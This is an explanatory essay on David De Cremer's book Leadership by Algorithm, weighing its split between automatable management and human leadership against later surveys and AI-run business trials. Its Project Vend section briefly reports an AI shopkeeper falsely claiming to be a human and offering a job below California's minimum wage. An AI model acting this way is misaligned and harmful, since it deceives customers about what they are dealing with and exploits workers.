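# David De Cremer's "Leadership by Algorithm" (2020): its argument and its reception

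## The author, the book and its use of fiction

In *Leadership by Algorithm: Who Leads and Who Follows in the AI Era?* (2020), the behavioural scientist David De Cremer asks whether machines or people will run the organisations of the future. He argues that algorithms will take over most of management, which keeps an organisation stable and on target, but that leadership, which gives direction when things change, should stay with people.

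Harriman House, a British business publisher, published the 212-page book on 26 May 2020. De Cremer wrote it for managers, and early in Chapter 1 he warns that it is neither a technical manual nor a coding course. The publisher marketed it with the question "Will your next boss be a robot?" and talk of a power struggle between man and machine. De Cremer tends to be milder. In the Psychology of Technology Institute's interview, also titled *Leadership by Algorithm* (2020), he hopes for collaboration between people and machines and attributes much of the public's fear of AI to business and technology gurus.

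### De Cremer and his reasons for writing

De Cremer trained as a social psychologist at Leuven in Belgium and at Southampton, where he took a doctorate in 1999 on cooperation in social dilemmas, situations in which each person gains by holding back but everyone does better if all contribute. He later held a chair in management studies at Cambridge, and by 2020 he was provost chair and professor of management and organisations at the National University of Singapore's business school. His discipline is described in different ways. According to Harriman House's biography, he was once named the most influential economist in the Netherlands, and he told Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online business journal, that his background is in behavioural economics and that he is not a computer scientist. He also worked as a consultant to companies, and his earlier book on the Chinese technology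 firm Huawei had sold more than a million copies by the publisher's count.

De Cremer founded and directed the Centre on AI Technology for Humankind in Singapore. The Centre brings together psychology, behavioural economics, management, philosophy and computer science to study what AI can do for people, and does not build technology itself. Its guiding idea is that the end user of any technology should be human. He thinks developers easily lose sight of this. They become so absorbed in perfecting a system that the system becomes the goal, and everyone else has to adapt to it. He calls this the "innovation only bias". His example is Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which Facebook data was used to predict people's political preferences. By De Cremer's account, Zuckerberg admitted in a radio interview in April 2018 that he had thought like an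 engineer for most of his career and had not seen what happened on the platform as his responsibility.

De Cremer became dean of Northeastern University's business school in Boston in July 2023, according to the university's notice, *David De Cremer appointed dean of D'Amore-McKim School of Business*. The student newspaper The Huntington News (2026) reported that he would step down on 1 July 2026.

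The book grew partly out of De Cremer's teaching. Senior people in his executive classes kept asking why they should still learn soft skills, among which he counts decision-making, if machines were going to take over such tasks. They thought they would do better to learn to code. Over the previous 10 to 15 years, he had also met executives who were always pushing for more productivity and expected technology to solve any problem they had. He told the Psychology of Technology Institute that he had concluded many leaders feared AI without fully understanding it and were confusing what it could do with what they were responsible for.

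He gave Knowledge at Wharton a more academic reason. Writing about AI focused mostly on the technology, and he thought the social sciences and humanities were getting too little attention, although AI has to produce its results among people. He added that people already rely on algorithms to identify their taste, mostly without question, so an AI in a leadership position no longer seemed to him a wild fantasy.

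These motives explain the book's angle, but they also give reason for caution. The account of worried executives is a teacher's anecdote. De Cremer does not say how many there were, and people who sign up for executive classes may be more anxious about their skills than managers in general. He was also teaching the skills whose value they doubted, so he had a professional stake in the answer. His claim about soft skills may still be right, but it needs support from outside the classroom.

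### What the book means by AI and by an algorithm

In Chapter 1, De Cremer defines AI in its simplest form as a system that uses certain techniques to make external data more transparent. By "external" he means data available throughout organisations and society. People can then interpret the data more accurately, learn from it and find better ways of reaching their goals. This definition is so broad that, taken literally, it would cover a well-made spreadsheet. It also assumes that the goals belong to people, so it already contains part of the book's conclusion about who should lead.

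De Cremer describes algorithms more specifically, as "learned scripts for mathematical calculations" produced by machine learning, the technique behind most current AI. They find patterns in data that people might not see directly, and these patterns support predictions.

De Cremer mentions that companies already use AI to predict which employees will leave. Suppose a company has records of its past staff's pay, length of service and absences, and knows who resigned. A learning program starts with arbitrary weights for these items, compares its predictions with what happened, and adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the records as well as they can. The final weights are the learned script, which can then be used to estimate the probability that a current employee will leave. No programmer wrote the script, and it contains no explanation of why people resign or whether the company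 should keep them.

Computer scientists use "algorithm" for any finite step-by-step procedure, including a hand-written payroll rule. De Cremer's definition excludes such rules. This matters for discussions of software that manages people, because much workplace software runs on hand-written rules, alone or combined with algorithms in his sense.

His descriptions of these scripts are in some tension. In Chapter 1 they act autonomously, can "interact and partner" with the human world, and are on their way to being as much a part of social and working life as other human beings. Yet in the Psychology of Technology Institute interview he says that AI is basically statistics, without awareness, and that people are far too quick to credit it with human qualities and then see it as a rival. The two descriptions are compatible if "partner" is only a figure of speech for software that people use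 all day. A reader who takes the word literally will find the algorithm a more plausible boss than De Cremer ultimately does.

### The view from 2020

De Cremer's brief history of AI begins in 1956, with the eight-week summer workshop at Dartmouth College that brought together founders of the field such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. He quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do. Researchers could not keep such promises, criticism grew from the 1970s on, and by De Cremer's account the field partly stalled until the 2010s. It revived with AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind that in 2016 beat a world champion at Go, a board game that many had thought too complex for machines.

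This account is brief and leaves things out. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and De Cremer himself mentions chess when he tells the story to Knowledge at Wharton. But AlphaGo suits his purpose because it had learned to play Go well when nobody could write down rules for doing so, and because executives had heard of it.

After discussing Go, De Cremer turns to AI's economic value. He cites a forecast by the accounting and consulting firm PwC that AI, used at scale, could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and another estimate that AI in business could bring gains of $13 trillion or more within ten years. He expects the gains to come largely from changes in how companies manage and control their work. He supports this with a survey by Accenture, another consulting firm, in which 56% of the managers interviewed expected algorithms to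 bring such changes and 84% expected more interesting and effective work.

The trillions are forecasts, and the percentages record what managers expected at a time when, as De Cremer writes, interest in AI had become almost obsessive. Neither measures what AI had done. Consulting firms also sell advice on adopting AI. De Cremer seems aware of the problem elsewhere, because he complains to Knowledge at Wharton that many business leaders adopt AI because surveys show everyone else doing so, with little idea of what it would do for their own company. Chapter 1 relies on similar surveys. They are decent evidence of the mood that led executives to take his classes, but only weakly support predictions of how far algorithms would change management.

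De Cremer was writing about narrow AI, which does single tasks well but lacks what he calls general intelligence, the ability to do many different tasks very well and to understand the context of each. A program like AlphaGo could beat a champion and do nothing else. This was a fair description of the systems that companies were using in 2020, but it fits the general-purpose models of 2026 badly. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of his views, AI could acquire general intelligence over time, though never "a soul".

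### How the argument runs

The book consists of a prologue, ten chapters and a conclusion. Richard Gill, reviewing it for the investment site Master Investor, reports that the prologue presents AI as so disruptive that firms that fail to adapt may have no future. De Cremer also lists AI's benefits there, from lower costs to help with food production and climate change, and asks how to get the most out of AI without undermining its purpose of serving people. The rest of the book addresses that question.

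The first three chapters are "Entering a New Era", "The Leadership Challenge in the Algorithm Age" and "Leading by Algorithm: Rushing In". Chapter 4, "Management Controls, Leadership Conquers", introduces the distinction between management and leadership, on which the book's answer depends. The next two chapters cover management ("Bridging Management and Algorithms") and leadership ("Algorithms and Leadership").

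From Chapter 7, "The Day that Empowerment Changed", the titles turn to how people and algorithms might work together. Chapter 8 is "Co-Creation as a New Beginning?". De Cremer uses "co-creation" to mean people and algorithms producing results jointly, with people setting the purpose. Chapter 9, "The Art of Leadership: Purpose and Inclusion", names the two things he wants leaders to be good at. In a 2021 Goodreads review, Alvin Soh summarises purpose as vision and ethics, and inclusion as connecting people, earning trust, valuing diversity and showing humility. Chapter 10 is "What Will Be and What Should Be". Gill reports that, in the conclusion, De Cremer asks people to manage their appetite for innovation carefully so that it does not damage human identity.

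According to the business-summary company getAbstract's *Leadership by Algorithm*, De Cremer spends the first third of the book arguing that AI is a strong contender to become chief executive soon, and the rest explaining why it will not take over that role. In the first part, he argues that change keeps accelerating, that business may be unrecognisable by 2030, and that algorithms may come to make every decision, including strategic ones. This is possible now because data are everywhere, computing is fast and cheap, and storage is inexpensive. The counterargument is that algorithms work without feeling or empathy, and that they can take over only if people let them.

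Gill's review is easier to understand if you know the order of the book's argument. Gill writes that De Cremer argues algorithms can replace almost any feature of good leadership, and a few lines later that he says they lack the empathy and the ability to build relationships that leaders need. The two statements conflict, but they make better sense as the book's opening case and the reply to it. The drawback of this structure is that someone who stops after 70 pages will come away with roughly the opposite of what De Cremer thinks.

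The title of Chapter 10 points to a further difficulty by pairing "what will be", a forecast, with "what should be", a judgement about what is good. De Cremer's claim about management is mostly a forecast, but his claim about leadership is both, because he holds that AI cannot do the work and that people ought not to hand it over. Better machines could prove the forecast wrong without disproving the judgement.

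### The algorithm as hero

De Cremer opens Chapter 1 by recalling the boy in a 1985 song by the British band Dire Straits, who "did the walk of life" and became a hero in many children's fantasies. He then says that the 21st century has a non-human hero, and that people now admire algorithms in all walks of life. He returns to this idea a few pages later, at the start of the passage on organisations, where he describes "our new hero" as the algorithm in action and says its influence is growing fastest wherever companies hope to save a lot of money.

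The joke is slight, but it helps the argument. It turns a piece of statistics into a character whom readers can picture getting the top job, and the first third of the book needs such a character. It also invites readers to treat software as an independent being, a habit De Cremer warns against in his interviews.

Whether a longer fictional story frames the book is unconfirmed. Gill's account of the prologue, getAbstract's summary and the reader reviews on Goodreads don't mention one. Gill's review does mention two fictional characters, the android Mr Data from *Star Trek* and Victor Meldrew, the security guard in a BBC comedy who loses his job to a box with an answering machine. Both appear to be Gill's own illustrations.

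## Why De Cremer expects algorithms to take over management

De Cremer describes management as the opposite of chaos. He told Knowledge at Wharton that companies needed order when they grew large in the early 20th century, and that managers provided it with procedures and metrics. By metrics he means key performance indicators (KPIs), the numbers a company uses to check whether it is reaching its goals. Management in this sense means preserving the status quo and keeping work to plan.

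He calls the result a more or less closed system, in which the rules and measures stay fixed and the main question is how well people score on them. In the Psychology of Technology Institute interview, he dates it to 1911, when the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor published his book on scientific management. Taylor had timed factory workers with a stopwatch to find the most efficient way of doing each task.

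Algorithms suit such a setting because they are fast, consistent and accurate, and because managers have already turned most of what they want to know into numbers. De Cremer adds that AI as companies knew it in 2020 worked well on stationary data, meaning data whose patterns don't change over time, so that a rule learned from last year's records remains valid this year. Managers who keep a company stable also keep its data stationary, which creates the conditions in which software can do their work.

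De Cremer expects the change to be gradual. AI first advises by supplying information and then slowly moves into management jobs, which he calls "management by algorithm", a pun on the MBA degree. When Knowledge at Wharton asked about the limits, he said "there are no limits" from the narrow point of view of management.

The scope of De Cremer's prediction varies between sources. According to Gill's review, he writes in the book that algorithms will inevitably replace some management jobs. In the Psychology of Technology Institute interview, he predicts that they will replace many or even most managerial jobs in the short term, and in Knowledge at Wharton, that they will take over almost any managerial task at some point in the future. A firm could automate most of its managers' tasks and still employ the managers to do other things. De Cremer also says that automation tends to break jobs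 into tasks and that machines take over several of them, which fits his prediction about tasks better than his predictions about jobs.

### Where the distinction comes from

De Cremer says the difference between management and leadership is well known in the literature. It became a standard topic in business schools through Abraham Zaleznik's *Managers and Leaders* (1977). Zaleznik, a Harvard Business School professor and psychoanalyst, argued that managers and leaders are different kinds of people. In his account, managers value rationality and control and take their goals from what the organisation needs, while leaders have a personal stake in their goals and change what other people think is possible. The organisational scholar Herminia Ibarra is sceptical of this distinction. In *When a leader is not a manager and other modern myths*, she traces it to the sociologist Max Weber, who contrasted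 impersonal authority based on rules with the authority of exceptional individuals. She thinks people now use the distinction as shorthand for separating the noble from the slavish.

De Cremer's version is closer to John Kotter's in *What Leaders Really Do* (1990). Kotter, also at Harvard, treated management and leadership as two kinds of activity that every company needs, and he rejected the view that one person cannot do both. Managers plan and budget, organise and staff, and control the results. Leaders set a direction, get people to line up behind it and keep them motivated. Software could be written from Kotter's account of control, in which managers compare results with the plan, detect deviations and act on them. He likens organising to architecture, which depends on what fits a particular context, so his account of it could not be used in the same way.

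Kotter holds that managers cope with complexity, while leaders cope with change. But De Cremer tells Knowledge at Wharton that AI falls short as a leader partly because it has a problem dealing with complexities. Kotter probably uses the word for large organisations with many parts, and De Cremer probably uses it for ambiguous or unpredictable situations. Large organisations are often ambiguous too, though, and to that extent De Cremer's doubt about AI as a leader also applies to AI as a manager.

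### An example: predicting who will quit

De Cremer counts software that predicts resignations as AI already doing managerial work. Suppose a call centre uses it to estimate each employee's probability, p, of leaving within a year. If replacing someone costs £10,000 and a £1,000 bonus cuts a person's chance of leaving by a quarter, the bonus saves an average of 0.25 × p × £10,000, or £2,500 × p. It therefore saves more than it costs when p is above 0.4.

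When the software is an adviser, a manager reads the list of probabilities and chooses who gets a bonus. Once it is a manager in De Cremer's sense, the software pays the bonus to everyone with a probability above 0.4. The step between the two is small. A company looking for savings will notice that a manager who always follows the list only adds delay.

The program can't estimate the bonus's effect from records of who left, because they don't show who would have stayed for another £1,000. The figure of a quarter has to come from another source, perhaps an experiment in which the company pays the bonus to a random half of the people at risk of leaving. Somebody also has to decide which employees the company wants to keep, and whether it is fair to reward people who are likely to leave and give nothing to a loyal colleague whose p is 0.1.

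Another employee, with a p of 0.55, wants to leave because she can't stand her team leader. The bonus won't help much. A human manager would have to find out what is wrong, move her to another team and deal with the team leader. If a competitor opens across the road and offers higher wages, the old probabilities will be too low until the data include enough new resignations.

The language models of 2026 could talk with the unhappy employee and suggest the transfer, though she might not tell them the truth. The narrow AI De Cremer was writing about was far less capable, so automation may reach further into management than his argument about closed systems can explain.

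### What managers do all day

In *2025: A Race Odyssey*, an essay for university leaders, Don Olcott (2024) says that giving management tasks to AI and people-oriented work to human leaders tends to ignore the overlap between them. He is answering Hougaard, Carter and Stembridge, but the objection also applies to De Cremer, whom he cites elsewhere in the essay. Olcott states it in a few sentences and gives no examples of the overlap.

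Zaleznik's article gives a good example. In the early 1920s the General Motors engineer Charles Kettering was developing an air-cooled copper engine. The heads of the manufacturing divisions opposed it, and in 1923 the company dropped the project. Alfred Sloan, who ran the company, had to uphold that decision without losing Kettering, who was threatening to leave, or offending Pierre du Pont, who had backed him. Sloan told Kettering that the problem was the people, not the engine, and proposed a separate division where Kettering could develop it himself. The divisions went on building conventional cars, and nothing came of the copper engine. A KPI would probably not have helped Sloan handle this conflict, yet Zaleznik presents it as an example of management, not leadership, and compares such work to that of diplomats and mediators.

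Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, studied how ordinary this sort of work is. In *The Manager's Job* he recalls following five chief executives for a week with a stopwatch, much as Taylor had done with factory workers. They ran a consulting firm, a teaching hospital, a school system, a high-technology firm and a manufacturer of consumer goods. Thinkers50's *The Nature of Managerial Work*, a summary of the 1973 book based on the study, puts the median time spent on any one issue at nine minutes. The executives preferred talk to documents, and current, specific problems to routine ones. Mintzberg had already concluded in *Managerial Work* (1971) that there was "virtually no science in managerial work". The sample was tiny, but a replication with four top managers, *Mintzberg was Right!*, supported his findings in all important respects.

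De Cremer has an answer to the 1973 study: chief executives are the people he would call leaders, so it is no surprise if their days don't look like a closed system. Mintzberg's later work is harder to answer. For *Managing* (2009) he spent a day with each of 29 managers at all levels. One was Fabienne Lavoie, the head nurse on a surgical ward in Montreal, who worked from 7:20 a.m. to 6:45 p.m. Within a few minutes she discussed a dressing with a surgeon, rearranged her scheduling board, checked on a patient with a fever, phoned to fill a vacancy and chatted with a patient's relative. Software could do the scheduling, and perhaps find someone for the vacant shift. But Lavoie did these tasks in between the others, and what she learned at a bedside could change the schedule.

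De Cremer's conclusion may simply follow from his definition of management. He comes close to admitting this when, having said that there are no limits, he explains, "That is because of the way we define management". If management means the part of running a company that procedures and metrics can capture, then of course software can do it. Any task that turned out to need a human would count as leadership, so no evidence could count against the prediction.

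The best reply is that De Cremer is describing what companies have made of management, whatever else it could have been. He says firms have KPIs for everything, to the point of "KPI fatigue", and that these push people towards short-term goals and external rewards. If the call centre judges its team leaders only on call times and absences, it can hand those numbers to software and believe it has automated the whole job, even if the team leaders also settled quarrels and trained beginners.

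This reply makes the prediction testable, because firms differ in how far they manage by numbers. But it also gives the technology less credit. Algorithms would take over in firms that manage mainly by numbers partly because those firms had stopped noticing the rest of a manager's job.

### How far the prediction has come true

Researchers call software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers "algorithmic management". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked managers which of 15 tools their firms used, from software that allocates shifts to software that sanctions poor work, for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues surveyed workers instead for *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (2025), as did Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, for *Algorithmic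 management in European workplaces* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) reports the newest company figures, from a Eurobarometer survey of October 2026.

| Source | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | Firm has at least one tool: US 90%, four European countries 79% on average, Japan 40% |
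| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | 70,316 people across the EU, by phone, 2024–25 | Software allocates working time for 24% of workers; about 2% face every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management |
| Eurofound | EU employees, 2024 | A program monitors performance for 19%, allocates tasks for 18% and sets hours for 10% |
| Aloisi and De Stefano | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies, 2026 | 42% use AI or algorithmic management |

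The American figure of 90% is less dramatic than it sounds, because a firm counts if it has a single tool, even one that only collects data or doesn't use AI. Some of these tools will run on hand-written rules, which De Cremer's definition of an algorithm excludes. The surveys of workers give a better idea of how many people are managed by software. Their figures for scheduling differ (24% and 10%), perhaps because the questions were worded differently.

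De Cremer's prediction depends on software moving from giving advice to making decisions, and many firms seem more hesitant to use it for more serious decisions. In the four European countries, the OECD found tools for instructing workers in 69% of firms, monitoring them in 67% and evaluating them in only 35%. Across all six countries surveyed, 23% of firms had software that rewards good performance and 14% had software that sanctions poor performance. The United States is the exception, with adoption averaging about 90% for all three types of tool and more than three-quarters of managers reporting at least ten of the 15 tools. European firms could presumably buy the same products, so regulation, attitudes and negotiations with workers probably explain their restraint better than technical limits do.

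One of the 15 tools monitors the content or tone of conversations, calls and emails, and companies now record some of the talk that Mintzberg could only observe in person. In 1971 he complained that most of a manager's information was never written down, and he wanted researchers to model the manager "as a programmed system".

Managers' answers in the OECD survey mostly suggest that they use the tools for advice. Of those using them, 60% thought their decisions had improved, partly because they had more freedom to make them. About a third said they now needed more social skills, such as empathy and conflict resolution, which fits poorly with the idea that management doesn't involve dealing with people. But 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision went wrong. The survey covered only people still working as mid-level managers, so it missed any whom software had replaced.

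Six years later, De Cremer's prediction about managerial tasks looks accurate. These surveys provide no support for his prediction that most managerial jobs would soon be automated, because none of them counts such jobs.

### The Amazon warning

De Cremer does not welcome everything he predicts. He told the Psychology of Technology Institute in an interview that many Amazon employees on assembly lines leave because they feel treated like robots. He said their supervisors are algorithms that can, in certain circumstances, fire people without human intervention. If he is right, software at Amazon already manages workers instead of only advising managers. However, he gave no figures or source, and his explanation of why people leave is hard to establish without a comparison with similar jobs that have human supervisors.

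Surveys of other workplaces make the complaint plausible. In FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), a survey of over 6,000 Nordic union members, 76% of workers in sectors like warehousing and telemarketing had experienced some form of algorithmic management. They reported less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also found more stress and less autonomy where software tracks workers' location and directs their work, which happens mostly in mining, transport and logistics. They found no significant harm where it tracks activity and evaluates results, as it often does in finance. Eurofound, however, links performance monitoring to exhaustion and work–family conflict, especially in jobs that are already strained. Each of these studies covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the software causes the stress or firms install it where work is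 already stressful.

De Cremer thinks the purpose of management is stability, so if the software does drive people out, it fails by his own standard. It could cause the same resignations that a company uses another program to predict.

The law may also keep people in management jobs that software could do. Aloisi and De Stefano want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to guarantee workers an independent human review of decisions and to hold employers responsible for software they buy. At the end of November 2026, European Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December.

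## Why he argues that leadership should stay human

De Cremer argues both that algorithms cannot lead and that they should not, and he tends to combine the two arguments. He told Knowledge at Wharton that it is up to people how they use AI, because they can take perspective, think ahead and reason abstractly. There he draws a conclusion about authority from a claim about ability.

He is also inconsistent about how long machines will fall short. In the same interview he says people have unique qualities that technology will "never" have. Yet he expects AI to miss what emotions mean in human life for at least "decades to come", and he is not too optimistic about putting a soul into a machine in the next few decades. Many of his other claims come with phrases like "at this moment" or "as we know it today", so newer systems can provide evidence for or against them.

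### Creativity

De Cremer defines a creative idea as one that is new, useful and meaningful to people. He expects machines to supply most of the novelty, because they can search through combinations far faster than people can. People then have to judge which combinations are good. He gives the example of experiments in which an AI invented pizzas from a list of ingredients. Some were appealing, but few people would eat others, such as pineapple with Marmite (a salty yeast spread), and the AI could not tell the difference.

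His other example, from the Psychology of Technology Institute interview, is the Post-it note. Inventors usually start with a problem, but here they started with a rather weak adhesive, and someone saw only later that it could hold reminders on a wall or a screen. De Cremer calls this "reverse causal thinking" and says AI cannot do it.

De Cremer has a good point about cases where nobody has yet decided what would count as success. The pizza example doesn't show much, though, because an AI with ratings of a few thousand pizzas could learn that Marmite divides people, without tasting any. He also worries that people let algorithms tell them what their taste is, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms know nothing about it.

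In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can choose which experiments are worth running. They gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. A separate coding program ran the experiments they proposed, so programming skill did not count. For each problem, the researchers compared the computing time a model needed with the time the best human attempt needed to reach the same score, so a model that needs 10 hours where the expert needs 20 gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

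They also checked the models' ideas for originality. None of the 540 submissions contained a component missing from the existing literature. None of the human submissions did either, and 72% of the human submissions were combinations of known parts. So on these problems the models were good at combining things, as De Cremer would expect, and also at choosing between combinations, which he reserves for people.

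De Cremer could reply that every TasteVal problem came with a score, and he accepts that AI handles accurately defined problems well. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the result for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on, and the Post-it was an example of that choice.

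A benchmark from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, comes closer to it. The benchmark, called TASTE, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, and guessing would score about 50%. De Cremer's doubt still looks reasonable on this narrow question, although people seem to find such judgements hard too, given the 77% agreement.

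### Emotion and authentic intelligence

De Cremer accepts that machines can respond to feelings. Given enough data, he says, software will read a face or a tone of voice, put the emotion in a category and react as people usually do. He calls these surface-level emotions and thinks they will be enough for most dealings with people, who warm almost automatically to anyone who pays attention to them. But friendships and long-term bonds, he argues, depend on a genuine understanding of what people feel, which machines lack. He calls this understanding "authentic intelligence", a play on the initials AI.

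This concedes a lot. Suppose an employee's father dies, and she gets a message offering her a week off and asking how she is coping. De Cremer would say the message is worth more from a human boss because the boss means it. But she can't directly observe whether her boss means it, just as she can't see what happens inside the software.

Noponen, Auvinen and Sajasalo (2023), in *The Search for Authenticity in Artificial-Intelligence-Enhanced Leadership*, point out that leaders count as authentic partly because their followers see them that way. An AI that always acted on its company's goals might seem more authentic than a manager who privately disagreed with them. But the paper's own example shows that such an AI could still fail the people it manages. Sam, a fictional Uber driver based on research with real ones, escapes from a passenger who tries to harass her. The software that manages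 her is built to maximise rides and has no way of dealing with what happened. She then spends 40 minutes on hold to a call centre and gets a template answer, so involving people didn't guarantee care either.

De Cremer's own research makes the idea of authentic intelligence harder to defend. McGuire and De Cremer (2022), in *Algorithms, leadership, and morality*, compared reactions to a moral decision made by an algorithm, by a human leader, or by a human leader known to be humble. People found the algorithm's decision less fair, trustworthy and legitimate, and were less willing to accept it. But the humble leader did no better than the leader whose values they knew nothing about. If people care about a leader's inner qualities, evidence of humility should have helped. McGuire and De Cremer conclude that people prefer human leaders mostly just because they are human. The study had slightly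 fewer than the 176 participants needed to detect fairly large differences reliably, so it could have missed a small benefit of humility.

The preprint *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders* found that people were more willing to speak up to an algorithmic leader than to a human one when the task was cognitive. The difference disappeared on emotional tasks, where De Cremer's account suggests human leaders should have a clear advantage.

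Other results give De Cremer more support. Human Resources Online's *Employees more likely to quit when AI makes promotion and pay decisions* describes three online experiments at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, with nearly 700 participants. When AI decided on promotions or assessed performance, people felt less committed to their employer and more inclined to leave, which the article attributes to feeling dehumanised. The experiments measured stated intentions, and people in real jobs may put up with more. Still, feeling dehumanised is close to what De Cremer fears, and software that recognised employees' emotions might not prevent it.

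### Change and ambiguity

Leaders have to act when the old plan no longer fits and nobody can be sure of the right answer. De Cremer argues that people can handle such grey areas because they acquired intuition and a moral compass as they grew up, while computers work in ones and zeroes. The argument about ones and zeroes is poor, because a program can store a probability of 0.55 as easily as a yes or a no. The argument about upbringing is better, but De Cremer weakens it by adding that machines will come closer to people if researchers manage to train them the way we educate children.

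Businesses run by AI are a reasonable test, since customers, suppliers and staff keep doing things nobody planned for. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost, and at one point Claude claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer models and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks.

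That phase also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and discounts fell by about 80%. But it approved requests to treat customers leniently eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of its chief executive. Making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, did help.

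The case fits De Cremer's argument closely, since the procedures worked and the leadership failed. But Cash ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its blind spots. Its job was also mainly to set and enforce numerical targets, which De Cremer would call management rather than leadership.

The agents performed worst when something unusual happened. When an employee suggested a contract that would fix the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Many human shopkeepers wouldn't have known that either. The agents' reaction to a report of shoplifting is harder to excuse. The shopkeeper agent offered the person who made the report a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

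Andon Labs went on to larger businesses. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson doubts that humans could now run a vending machine much better than AI, but finds shops and cafés messier. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes the company's café in Stockholm. The AI manager, Mona, arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it ordered the bread too late for sandwiches. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that running the AI often cost as much as the day's takings or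 more.

The newest trial used stronger models. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Andon Labs gave three leading models $1,000 for each of five businesses and allowed no human help. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, but it sold nothing. However, 77 hours is very little time for a new business to make a profit, and a human founder might well have lost money too. The café also has no human-managed equivalent to compare it with.

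These trials support De Cremer's caution about handing a company to AI, but they give less support to his distinction between management and leadership. Ordering bread on time is clearly a management task, and he sees no limits to what AI can do in management. Project Vend also suggests that some of the failures come from missing tools and instructions, which developers can supply.

### Who sets the purpose and who answers for it

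De Cremer's other argument is that organisations exist to create value for people, so people should decide what that value is and take responsibility for the results. This would still hold if Mona's café were thriving, because a machine doesn't care about anyone. "If you die today, AI does not worry about that," he told Knowledge at Wharton. He wants people to be the stewards of their organisations and to use AI to keep those organisations stable.

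Clegg, Berti and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Management*, distinguish two kinds of autonomy. A machine has the first if it can adapt to surprises while doing a task, as when an AI finds a new baker after the old one lets the café down. Moral autonomy is the ability to choose objectives and judge whether they are good. Deciding whether the café should make as much money as possible or give local teenagers their first jobs requires moral autonomy. In Mona's case, the people at Andon Labs had already made that decision by telling the AI to run the café profitably.

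Clegg and colleagues also argue that delegating a decision does not remove responsibility for it. They warn that describing algorithms as powerful independent agents can help companies avoid blame. De Cremer risks contributing to this when he calls the algorithm a hero or a co-worker, though his argument about responsibility implies that companies remain accountable.

Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the AI that manages Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of the policy it had written and needed a reminder. Lateness on that scale would get people fired in many shops. But an employee who thought the decision unfair would need someone to complain to, and here there was a company. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's staff and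 says that, for now, nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

The arrangement also exposes a gap in De Cremer's argument. Human owners can set the purpose and answer for the results while an AI does nearly everything in between, including hiring and firing. This satisfies the demand for accountability without a human leader in the shop. To show that the leader must be human, De Cremer needs a further premise, that people can properly answer only for decisions they understood and could have stopped. This premise is plausible, because someone who approves hundreds of software decisions a day without reading them is only formally responsible for them.

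### Whether people want human leaders

De Cremer thinks employees share his view. *Human-algorithm collaboration works best if humans lead (because it is fair!)* (De Cremer and McGuire, 2022) reports two experiments, with 237 and 684 participants, on how people wanted to make decisions together with an algorithm. Participants considered the collaboration unfair when the algorithm led, and would give up substantial amounts of money to avoid it. They still wanted the algorithm involved, and preferred a split of about 60% human and 40% algorithm, which is closer to a partnership than "humans lead" suggests.

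Two other studies suggest the same conclusion. *Humans versus machines* found that people judged algorithmic recommendations fairer than fully automated decisions and about as fair as mainly human ones. In *Human–AI collaboration*, people preferred AI teammates that deferred to them and left them something useful to do.

The evidence on algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to rely on algorithms, is more mixed. De Cremer says it is strongest when a decision affects our own interests. Yet in a study covered by Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you*, 64% of participants chose an algorithm over a person to decide how much they earned for a set of tasks, though they were happier with the decisions humans made. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no aversion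 to the algorithm's answers. Perhaps people object less to getting answers from an algorithm than to having one in charge of them, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

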